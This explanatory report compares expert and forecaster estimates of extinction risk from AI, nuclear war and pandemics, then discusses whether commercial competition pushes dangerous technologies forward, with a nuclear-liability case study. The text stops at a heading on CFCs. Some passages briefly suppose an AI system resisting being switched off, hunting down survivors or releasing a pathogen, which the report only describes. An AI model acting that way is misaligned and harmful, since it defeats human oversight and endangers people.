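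The newest survey covers only AI, so it can't be used to rank the hazards. AI Impacts, a research group, has been polling AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the round published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited people who had published in six leading journals and conferences, and analysed 1,580 replies. The median estimate rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures.

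Only about a tenth of those invited replied, all in December 2024, long before the incidents of 2026. Their answers also depended heavily on wording. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when machines could do every occupation, they did not reach 50% until 2098. These are nearly the same event, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

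People who work on AI safety tend to give higher figures in public. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The article's summary changes "the next decade" to "this decade", which is less than half as long. Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of extinction at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. Palisade Research, which conducted the interviews, found people through its own contacts and admits that the sample is not representative. Others in the industry are dismissive. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, says in CityNews'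 *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) that such arguments are science fiction and help the companies recruit.

### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 forecasting tournament, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), was more careful than any of these surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts and ran it from June to October. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, superforecasters or experts. The organisers then merged the two groups so that they could try to persuade each other. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

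The organisers could not reward participants for correctly predicting extinction, so they rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years and gave prizes for well-argued explanations. For distant outcomes they used "reciprocal scoring", in which each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and earned more for coming close. The idea is that a person who understands the arguments on both sides should predict these answers well.

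People who scored well on reciprocal scoring, which measures how accurately they predict other people's forecasts, were less worried. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Rose Hadshar and the institute warn against reading too much into this. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often talk to one another, but no better at predicting experts.

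The forecasts on pathogens are weaker than the rest. The organisers feared that debating how to kill everyone with a pathogen might produce dangerous ideas, so they asked about it only in private surveys before and after the tournament. Fourteen biological experts answered the first survey, and seven answered the second.

### How the order changes

Nuclear war ranked above AI in almost every near-term forecast, but the gap narrowed over longer periods. Each expert figure in this table comes from specialists in that hazard.

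| Outcome | Superforecasters, nuclear | Superforecasters, AI | Experts, nuclear | Experts, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 1.83% | 0.73% | 3.4% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 2.13% | 8% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.38% | 0.55% | 3% |

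Superforecasters ranked nuclear war as the most likely cause of catastrophe throughout the century, while experts ranked AI first by 2050. Both groups ranked AI first for extinction by 2100, because they thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone. Dividing the median extinction forecasts by the median catastrophe forecasts implies that superforecasters expected about one in six AI catastrophes and one in 54 nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction. For experts, the ratios were one in four and one in 15. These ratios are rough, since a ratio of medians can differ from the median of individual forecasters' ratios, but they fit the argument that a nuclear war would end without attacks on people in remote places, while a hostile AI system could search for them.

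Superforecasters thought extinction by nuclear war about six times as likely as extinction by pandemic. Experts thought extinction by pandemic nearly twice as likely as extinction by nuclear war, with median estimates of 1.01% and 0.55%. Bridget Williams and the institute are therefore wrong to state that every group ranked biological risk last for both catastrophe and extinction. The institute and Hadshar make a similar mistake in their summary when they write that Ord and the superforecasters agree about the ratios between the risks. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' figure for AI is only about five times their figure for nuclear war.

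The ranking compares estimates from different groups of experts. Thirteen nuclear specialists estimated nuclear risk, seven biological specialists estimated biological risk, and about thirty AI specialists estimated AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that experts in other fields gave nuclear extinction a median of 0.19%, about a third of what the nuclear specialists gave. Specialists may give higher estimates because they understand the hazard better, or because they chose to study a hazard that already worried them. With only seven biological specialists, one or two different answers could have changed the ranking of pandemics and nuclear war.

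### What they disagree about

The two groups' median estimates differed by only a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe, but by a factor of seven for nuclear extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some participants thought that a war between India and Pakistan could cool the planet disastrously, while others doubted that even a global war would.

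They also disagreed about which historical record to start from. The most common starting point was zero past nuclear catastrophes, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two wartime uses in 77 years, which is 1.3% or 2.6% a year, and then asked how often such a use would grow into a catastrophe. One team noted that this choice alone could change the estimate tenfold or more. People who gave high estimates put more weight on the near misses of the Cold War.

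Participants had centuries of data on natural pandemics. Most teams thought that, historically, a disease killed over 1% of humanity within five years about once every 300 years. That rate implies a chance of more than 20% by 2100, but most participants gave much lower estimates because medicine has improved. They disagreed about how hard it would be to engineer a germ that was deadly and contagious enough, and about whether anyone would want to. States can control bullets and bombs more easily than a contagious weapon, which they cannot aim.

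The experts gave much higher forecasts than superforecasters for a vast engineered pandemic, but similar ones for the routes by which it might start, such as a laboratory escape or an attack by a state or terrorists. Williams suggests that one or both groups failed to connect their forecasts for the pandemic with those for its causes, or that the experts had in mind a route they hadn't been asked about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

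Superforecasters and experts disagreed most about AI, partly because they disagreed about whether anyone would build very powerful systems this century. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI systems could completely replace human workers. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The gap narrowed only from ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement was about what such systems would do.

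Sceptics raised the same practical obstacles to killing everyone as RAND later did. They added that an AI system would gain little by hunting down people in remote places, and that people would keep AI away from critical systems. More worried experts replied that companies would hand those systems over to AI for efficiency, and that an AI system would need to succeed only once.

Much of this disagreement may come from people's general attitudes to risk rather than from the particular hazards. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Nuclear war and AI raise quite different technical questions, so a general attitude probably affects the answers to both. Some people start from how rarely catastrophes on this scale have happened and need strong evidence to move away from that,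 while others start from a scenario in which one happens and look for reasons why it wouldn't.

### Why debate moved so few minds

Four months of discussion, with payments for persuasive arguments, barely changed either group's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this is puzzling if participants weighed evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. In support of this, they found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

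Participants blame the format too. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most. The organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions and asked each person to concentrate on at least 15, which left little time for the few points that mattered most. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters remembered decades of exaggerated claims about AI and assumed the current ones were exaggerated too, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Others complained in comments on the announcement that they were arguing in slow written threads with strangers with anonymous usernames. One waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the subject by the time they came. According to another comment, half of the experts dropped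 out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

A better format might have helped, but probably not much. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the organisers went back to a few participants, and most kept their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI, and asked them to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved much, and one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap. For a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. So the sceptics seem mainly to doubt that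 AI could do so much damage this century.

### Who has been right so far?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 detailed questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

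The experts' record on AI is not enough reason to believe their forecasts about extinction, because they expected too much of technology in other fields. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, finds the two groups about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two crude formulas, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend.

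The correlations between accuracy on these short-range questions and estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero, so the organisers could not use accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust, as they had hoped to do.

Probability theory explains why a result can leave such an argument unsettled. To compare two views, A and B, after seeing some evidence, one multiplies the earlier odds by how much better A predicted that evidence:

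new odds of A against B = old odds × P(evidence | A) ÷ P(evidence | B)

The Olympiad result favours the experts' view of AI progress by 8.6 to 2.3, or almost four to one. It is much weaker evidence about danger, because a sceptic can accept that AI is advancing quickly and still doubt that it will kill anyone. The researchers compared the participants most and least worried about AI and found that the two groups had made similar forecasts on 45 shorter-range indicators. When two groups make the same forecast, the fraction in the formula is 1 and the result favours neither.

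The underestimates are still a good reason to raise the superforecasters' figures for AI, since their confidence rested partly on expecting slow progress. When asked to suppose that AI could fully replace human workers by 2070, they put the risk at about 1%, and an earlier date might raise their estimate somewhat further. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030.

### RAND and the Doomsday Clock

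Official assessments mostly avoid ranking the hazards. A 2022 US law required the government to assess global catastrophic risks, and RAND did much of the work. Henry Willis and colleagues published the result, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, in October 2024. They covered AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. For each hazard, they discussed its likelihood, its possible consequences and the quality of the evidence.

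The report concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, mainly because of human activity. It described AI partly as something that could worsen other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics, which a list of separate percentages cannot show. The report's caution makes it less quotable than Ord's table but also harder to misuse. An official who has to divide a budget would still need a way to compare the hazards.

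At the other extreme, the Doomsday Clock reduces all threats to one figure, the time to midnight, where midnight stands for global catastrophe. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, founded by Manhattan Project veterans, introduced it in 1947 at seven minutes to midnight. A board of experts now sets it each January. In January 2026 they moved it from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been, citing nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI.

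The Clock's four-second move forward does not correspond to any change in probability, and nobody can work out how much of it is due to AI. The Clock also moves too slowly to follow a crisis, and it stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis. It is a good way to draw attention to the experts' statement, which is more informative than the time.

### Probability is not priority

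A government that wanted to save as many lives as possible should base its spending on how likely each disaster is, how bad it would be, how much others already spend on preventing it, and how much difference more money would make. Researchers usually call the last three scale, neglectedness and tractability.

To see how scale affects the order, take the superforecasters' medians and suppose that extinction kills all 8.2 billion people, while every lesser catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of them. Expected deaths by 2100 are then:

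AI: 0.38% × 8.2 billion + 1.75% × 820 million ≈ 46 million

Nuclear war: 0.074% × 8.2 billion + 3.93% × 820 million ≈ 38 million

Engineered pathogens: 0.01% × 8.2 billion + 0.79% × 820 million ≈ 7 million

On these figures, nuclear war is about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI accounts for slightly more expected deaths. AI would lose that small lead if a typical nuclear catastrophe killed 15% of humanity instead of 10%, which would raise the expected deaths from nuclear war to about 54 million. Also counting the future generations that extinction would prevent puts AI much further ahead.

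Counting deaths leaves out other kinds of permanent loss, such as a lasting tyranny. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimated a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI advances rapidly. The forecast does not imply that those governments would be permanent, but nuclear war and pandemics pose no obvious equivalent risk.

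Neglectedness matters because the first money spent on a problem usually achieves more than later money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one hazard has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and already receives $1 billion a year, another has a 0.4% chance and receives $10 million, and each doubling of spending removes a tenth of the risk. An extra $10 million would cut the larger risk by about 0.006 percentage points. The same amount would double spending on the smaller risk and cut it by 0.04 points, more than six times as much.

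Funding for work on nuclear risk shows how quickly this can change. Ord notes that the MacArthur Foundation supplied about 45% of non-government funding for this work, then withdrew. A donation of the same size is now a much larger share of the total, regardless of any change in the chance of war.

Tractability is the hardest of the three factors to estimate. Society would give up very little by not making mirror bacteria, so even a small risk from them may deserve early attention. Spending money to reduce a large risk from AI would be wasteful if nobody knew how to do it, although research to find out might still be worthwhile.

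The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, assign 100 new researchers, and spend $50 billion if nobody was yet spending anything. According to Hadshar, both groups gave AI the largest share of the money and the researchers, even though superforecasters thought nuclear catastrophe more likely. The one exception was that superforecasters put nuclear risk first when they divided the $50 billion after the tournament. That question told them to ignore existing spending, so they probably favoured AI in their other answers because they thought it was more neglected.

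### Counting the same disaster twice

If terrorists used an AI system to design a germ that killed a billion people, one analyst would record an AI catastrophe, another would record a pandemic, and a third might include the deaths in both totals. Tournament participants listed biological and nuclear weapons among the ways AI could cause extinction, and CityNews begins its list of AI doomsday scenarios with nuclear winter and bioweapons. RAND's 2025 study of extinction by AI also began with nuclear weapons and pathogens.

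The ranking can depend on how analysts handle this overlap. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% from pandemics made without AI, 2% from pandemics that need AI, and 2% from all other AI disasters. If analysts count the pandemics that need AI under AI, the totals are 4% for AI and 1% for biology. If they count them under biology, the totals are 3% for biology and 2% for AI. Counting them under both gives 4% for AI and 3% for biology, which add up to 7% instead of 5% because the same 2% is counted twice.

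The tournament's figures may include some of this double counting. The experts' medians for catastrophe from AI and from nuclear war add up to 20%, the same as their median for catastrophe from all causes, which should also include pandemics. Double counting would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove it, because the organisers asked about the total separately and medians from different people need not add up.

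When choosing policies, it is better to ask how much of the danger a particular measure would remove. In the invented example, a perfect safeguard on AI would remove 4 points of risk, and a perfect defence against pandemics would remove 3. These can add up to more than the total because each figure is the effect of one measure taken alone. The same approach works for the 2025 forecast, in which biological specialists estimated that highly capable AI would make a large human-caused epidemic about five times as likely. Most of that risk would depend on AI, but screening DNA orders could reduce it without any change to an AI system.

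### Who does the ranking?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked at research centres on existential risk, argue that a small and unrepresentative group dominates the field. They describe its outlook as a "techno-utopian approach", which holds that humanity's potential lies largely in advanced technology, that future people matter enormously, and that failing to reach this potential would be a disaster comparable to extinction. People who reject those values may disagree about which outcomes are existential catastrophes, even before they estimate any probabilities. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of extinction from this philosophy and give more attention to what makes societies vulnerable. They also want the public to have a larger role in deciding which risks to accept.

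The tournament gives them some support. About 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has funded much of the research on existential risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Williams acknowledges that the institute recruited partly through organisations concerned with existential risk, and that its biological experts were probably more worried than typical health-security specialists. The pattern is stronger among leaders of the field. When 59 of them were surveyed in February 2026, their median estimate was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

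Selection cannot be the whole explanation. AI Impacts chose people by what they had published, without regard to their views on risk, and their median estimate was 10%. However, only a tenth of them replied, and the question covered more than extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that users of Metaculus, a site anyone can join, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. People drawn to such sites and surveys may still be unusual, but they do not all belong to one movement.

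Asking the general public would bring different problems. The 478 college graduates whom the institute surveyed alongside the tournament gave nuclear war and AI each a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100. For nuclear war, that was nearly four times the nuclear specialists' figure. The graduates' estimates also depended heavily on how the organisers asked. The median estimate of the total risk of extinction was 5% when people gave a percentage, but about 1 in 30 million when they gave odds after seeing examples of very rare events. Nobody has tested whether the same effect occurs in experts, though an institute employee expected it to be smaller for them.

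Cremer and Kemp are therefore most convincing about values. A citizens' assembly could decide whether to spend more on preventing a nuclear war that might kill a billion people or a less likely disaster that might kill everyone. Experts have no special authority to make that choice, although the assembly could not answer technical questions such as how high soot rises or whether an AI system would resist being switched off.

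## Does capitalism push dangerous technologies forward?

Every estimate of the risk from AI or an engineered germ includes a guess about what people will choose to build. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, feared that commercial pressure was leaving them little choice. In his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) could make humans extinct.

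### Joy's warning

Joy began to worry in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. The book quoted a prediction that people would let machines make more and more decisions until switching them off would be suicidal. Joy saw some merit in the prediction, then learned that its writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's.

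Joy contrasted the new technologies with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Government laboratories had developed those weapons, mostly for military use, whereas companies were doing almost all the work on the new technologies, for profit. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an organism or robot that copies itself can spread out of control. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to require large facilities. Joy thought that knowledge alone might be enough to misuse the new technologies, which would let individuals cause mass destruction.

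In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy expected the danger to build up through many small advances, each of them sensible and profitable, and wrote that there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers". He said people were pursuing these technologies within an unchallenged "system of global capitalism". But he also blamed habit, desire and a "competitive need to know", and his main historical example was the Manhattan Project, a government programme.

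Joy's most vivid fear came from the engineer Eric Drexler, who had described "assemblers", molecular machines that could make almost anything. If assemblers that could copy themselves escaped, they might consume the living world and leave what nanotechnologists called "gray goo". Drexler had proposed protective machines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy feared that these machines might attack the biosphere too, and he thought defences against dangerous robots and germs would be no safer.

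Joy's alternative was "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue the knowledge behind them. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. American officials had realised that such weapons would be hard to create but easy for others to copy. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed. Joy knew that relinquishment would be harder to verify in a commercial field, because inspectors would need access to trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if they suffered greatly for it.

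The United States' decision to give up biological weapons in 1969 is a weaker precedent than Joy suggested. The country already had nuclear weapons, and no large industry depended on selling biological ones. We can therefore infer little from the decision about whether companies would give up something lucrative.

### The brakes that Joy overlooked

In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), John Seely Brown, who had run Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid argued that Joy had ignored the ways society steers technology. They called this "tunnel vision" and pointed out how often it had misled people before. In 1940 a physicist predicted that households would soon run on uranium. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power stations by 2000, but it had about 100. Cost, protest, regulation and technical trouble had all held back construction.

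Their best example was genetically modified food. The industry seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within a few years it faced lawsuits and regulation in Europe, attacks on seed companies in India and boycotts elsewhere. Aventis CropScience earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, then spent hundreds of millions of dollars dealing with contamination after traces of the corn turned up where they should not have been.

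Brown and Duguid also doubted that anything could copy itself without limit, because every replicator depends on its surroundings. They compared Joy with Thomas Malthus, whose reasoning in the 1790s implied that population could grow 256-fold by 2000 while food production grew only ninefold. Population grew about sixfold, and food kept pace. They warned that exaggerated fears can do harm, as Malthus's did when they helped to justify cruel treatment of the poor. Still, they hoped Joy's warning would lead people to create new institutions and so prove him wrong, much as Merton had described.

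The restraints on modified crops turned out to be mostly local. European shoppers still largely avoid them, but the area planted worldwide grew from about 44 million hectares in 2000 to around 200 million in the early 2020s. StarLink was also an easy case, because buyers could reject the corn and the company stayed in business and could pay. Neither would be true of a germ that had already spread around the world.

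Joy's forecast about nanotechnology failed. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely by 2020, but nobody has built one. He also expected electronic circuits made from single molecules to become enormously lucrative by about 2010, but manufacturers kept improving silicon instead. Companies sell products with extremely small parts, including computer chips and the fatty particles that carry some vaccines into cells, but none of these can copy itself. Drexler himself argued in 2004 that molecular manufacturing would not need self-copying machines.

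This failure supports Brown and Duguid's warning about extrapolation more than their confidence that society can slow technology down, because the obstacles were mainly technical. Profit can speed up a technology only if investors expect it to work. Mirror bacteria are the closest thing to gray goo that scientists now worry about, and the few who proposed making them did so mostly out of curiosity.

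Brown and Duguid were much less successful at predicting AI. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language skills or common sense of a five-year-old. They also cited a conference in 2000 where robotics experts gave a rating of zero out of five to the possibility that robots would eventually displace people. Chatbots can now hold long conversations and write working software, so Joy's guess that intelligent machines might be possible by 2030 looks far better than his forecast about assemblers.

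### The argument in four premises

The argument that capitalism drives dangerous technologies forward has four premises:

1. Companies have to adopt whatever pays, or they lose customers and investors to rivals that do.
2. A company that develops a profitable technology keeps much of the gain.
3. If the technology causes a catastrophe, the losses fall on everyone.
4. No company can prevent the catastrophe by stopping alone, because its rivals would carry on.

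If all four are true, companies will keep developing a technology even when everyone in the industry would prefer that they all stopped. This can happen even if nobody is greedy or ignorant of the danger.

Karl Marx gave a version of the first and fourth premises in *Capital* (1867). A manufacturer who installs a better machine can undercut competitors and still make an extra profit. Competitors then have to buy the machine too, the extra profit disappears, and the search for a better machine begins again. Marx thought competition forced individual capitalists to behave this way whatever their character. He mentions 26 pottery firms, including Wedgwood, that asked Parliament in 1863 to restrict child labour because they could not afford to restrict it voluntarily while their competitors still used it. Parliament extended the factory laws to the potteries the next year, which shows how a government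 can make the fourth premise false.

Marx was mostly concerned with harm to workers. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck extended the idea to hazards that threaten everyone. In *Risk Society*, published in 1986, he argued that industry produces dangers along with wealth, and that the rich cannot escape all of them. "Poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic," he wrote. Beck blamed industrial society and its faith in science more than private ownership, so his theory can explain a Soviet accident such as that year's Chernobyl disaster more easily than Marx's can.

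The journalist Garrison Lovely applied the argument to AI in a 2024 cover essay for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. He wrote that a machine able to do any job would be capitalists' dream worker, since it would need no wages or breaks and could not join a union. He summed up the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity". He has since written a book, *Obsolete*, about the AI industry's race to replace human workers. *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (*Jacobin*, 2026) discusses the book.

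People who admire markets can accept the argument too. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, by an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, explains it through externalities, which are harms that a decision causes to people other than those who make it. If a bakery is noisy, the neighbours can bargain with the baker, perhaps for free bread. If it pollutes a whole city, there are too many victims to bargain with, but the city can regulate it. Pollution that affects the whole world is harder to control because governments have to cooperate. AI is harder again because its benefits are large and immediate, while the harm would come much later and people disagree about whether it is real. The paper concludes that markets are likely to lead to an uncontrollable AI system that "probably kills everyone".

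That conclusion depends on the technical claim that such a system would be uncontrollable, which economics cannot establish. The second premise is also only partly true. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and most of the rest went to consumers. Since companies ignore many of the benefits to others as well as the costs, markets may develop useful technologies too slowly. The argument therefore works best for technologies whose worst case is bad enough to outweigh these benefits.

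The fourth premise is also weaker for some people than for others. A researcher who quits an AI company can expect a replacement to do nearly the same work, so quitting may achieve little. A comment on *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* points out that a chief executive has much more influence, since they decide how the company spends its money. A chief executive who expects a disaster cannot so easily use competitors as an excuse.

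### What a catastrophe would cost a company

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost to society is $10 trillion ÷ 10,000, or $1 billion. If the company behind the project is worth $1 billion, it can't lose more than that, because it would go bankrupt and its shareholders would not have to pay the rest. Its own expected loss is $1 billion ÷ 10,000, or $100,000. In general,

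company's expected loss = chance of disaster × the smaller of the damage and the company's worth

Suppose a $10 million safety measure would halve the risk. It would save society $500 million in expected damage but save the company only $50,000, so a company interested only in profit would not pay for it. Concern for its reputation would not change this, because the company's worth already includes its expected future profits. A company worth $1 trillion would have an expected loss of $100 million, so the same measure would save it $50 million and be worth paying for.

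Executives would also die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, but this may restrain them less than one would expect. A 1 in 10,000 chance of death is roughly an American's risk of dying on the roads in a year. At a rate of $10 million per life, avoiding that risk would be worth only $1,000 to an executive.

Lawyers call defendants "judgment-proof" if they can't pay what a court might award. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that AI developers are partly judgment-proof and also subject to a "winner's curse". If five companies each estimate the danger of a new system, and their estimates are right on average, the company with the lowest estimate is likely to spend least on safety and release first. The market leader may therefore be the company that most underestimates the danger.

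Trout would make developers pay for certain disasters, up to a limit, even if they were not at fault, and would require them to buy insurance. Companies would then pay every year for a remote loss they could otherwise ignore. He suggests that a limit far above about $200 billion would reduce how much AI work companies do without making them more careful. If the invented 1 in 10,000 risk were annual, insurance up to $200 billion would cost at least $20 million a year. That is 200 times the uninsured company's expected loss but a fiftieth of society's.

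Insurance cannot cover extinction, since nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. In a footnote, Joy quotes David Forrest's argument that if nanotechnology developers had to bear the full cost of destroying the biosphere, they should in theory never start. Joy adds that this leaves only government regulation, which he does not find comforting.

### How the law limits nuclear liability

Trout's model is the American nuclear industry. In 1954 Congress began letting private companies own reactors, but utilities largely refused to build them without affordable insurance, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recounts. Insurers would cover only part of the possible damage. In 1957 Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, which limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident. The limit was $560 million from 1959 to 1982, according to *Safety-Critical Protective Systems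 and Margins of Safety* (2020).

The limit is now much higher. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to $158 million for each reactor plus a possible 5% surcharge. The most that the industry would pay for one accident is therefore

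$500 million + 95 × $165.9 million ≈ $16.3 billion

The owners could spread their contributions over several years, since each reactor's share is limited to about $25 million a year. Congress would decide whether the government paid for any further damage. European limits can be far lower. Under the Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability, the minimum cover from private insurance, governments and other member states totals €1.5 billion, according to figures in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

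In return for the limit, operators give up most of their legal defences after a severe release, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The insurance also covers accidents with smaller releases, and it worked well after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, some of whom returned the money they had not used. The insurers paid about $71 million in total, about half of the $140 million then available from private cover.

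A worse accident would exceed the limit. Japan's 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for an American accident involving three reactors at one site would be limited to $47.8 billion. If a single reactor did $90 billion of damage, the industry would pay only about 18%. Critics call this limit a subsidy, because electricity companies do not pay for the worst damage they might cause.

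Removing the limit would not necessarily make operators pay more. Japanese law set no limit on the liability of Fukushima's operator, but the company could not afford the compensation and the government had to rescue it. As Trout argues, a company's ability to pay limits its liability in practice. A high legal limit backed by compulsory insurance can therefore provide more money for victims than unlimited liability for a company that goes bankrupt.

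Sharing the cost also gives American operators a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their power stations and collects good practices. Trout reports that one utility ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute sent them to the utility's board and the regulator. The utility then removed its chief executive and chief operating officer. Private companies can evidently restrain one another when each will pay for the others' mistakes and the government might step in.

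The history of the Act fits the argument about capitalism badly in one respect. In the 1950s private companies and insurers held back from a dangerous technology, and the government overcame their caution by limiting their losses. Once the limit was in place, though, the industry had the incentive the argument describes, to collect the profits and leave the worst losses to others.

### Hazards built without a market

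Communist countries also developed nuclear weapons, which suggests that capitalism is not the main cause of dangerous technologies. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and later built the largest nuclear arsenal in history. One could argue that competition with a capitalist superpower forced it to do so, but this explains China's bomb programme less well. China began the programme with Soviet help and finished it alone after the two communist governments fell out. In 1969 the two nuclear powers fought on their border.

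Biological weapons are an even better test of whether capitalism pushes dangerous technologies forward. After the United States gave them up, the Soviet Union greatly expanded the programme that later caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were still working on them in secret. Either way, no company stood to profit, and the American decision to stop did not end the arms race.

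State ownership did not make civilian technology safe either. On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut. Their reactor could surge in power when its cooling water boiled, and at low power the control rods meant to stop the reaction could briefly speed it up. Engineers had noticed the problem with the rods at another reactor in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not understand the danger. Soviet planners had wanted cheap electricity quickly and had built the reactor without the full containment structure usual in the West. Production targets thus created some of the pressure that profit might have created elsewhere, while secrecy prevented journalists, courts and independent inspectors from acting as a check.

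The Manhattan Project was a government programme too, although private companies did much of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors for a fee of one dollar, partly because critics had accused it of profiting from the First World War. Many scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned its attempt, but almost everyone else stayed, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

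Joy blames momentum, since the first test was only weeks away. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, argued that the United Nations should know about atomic weapons when it began its work. The United States was also still at war with Japan, a simpler motive that Joy understates. But Japan had no serious prospect of building a bomb, so the original reason for hurrying was gone. Scientific curiosity, military habit and the wish to justify an enormous expense can evidently keep a project going without any commercial pressure.

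### How companies gave up CFCs

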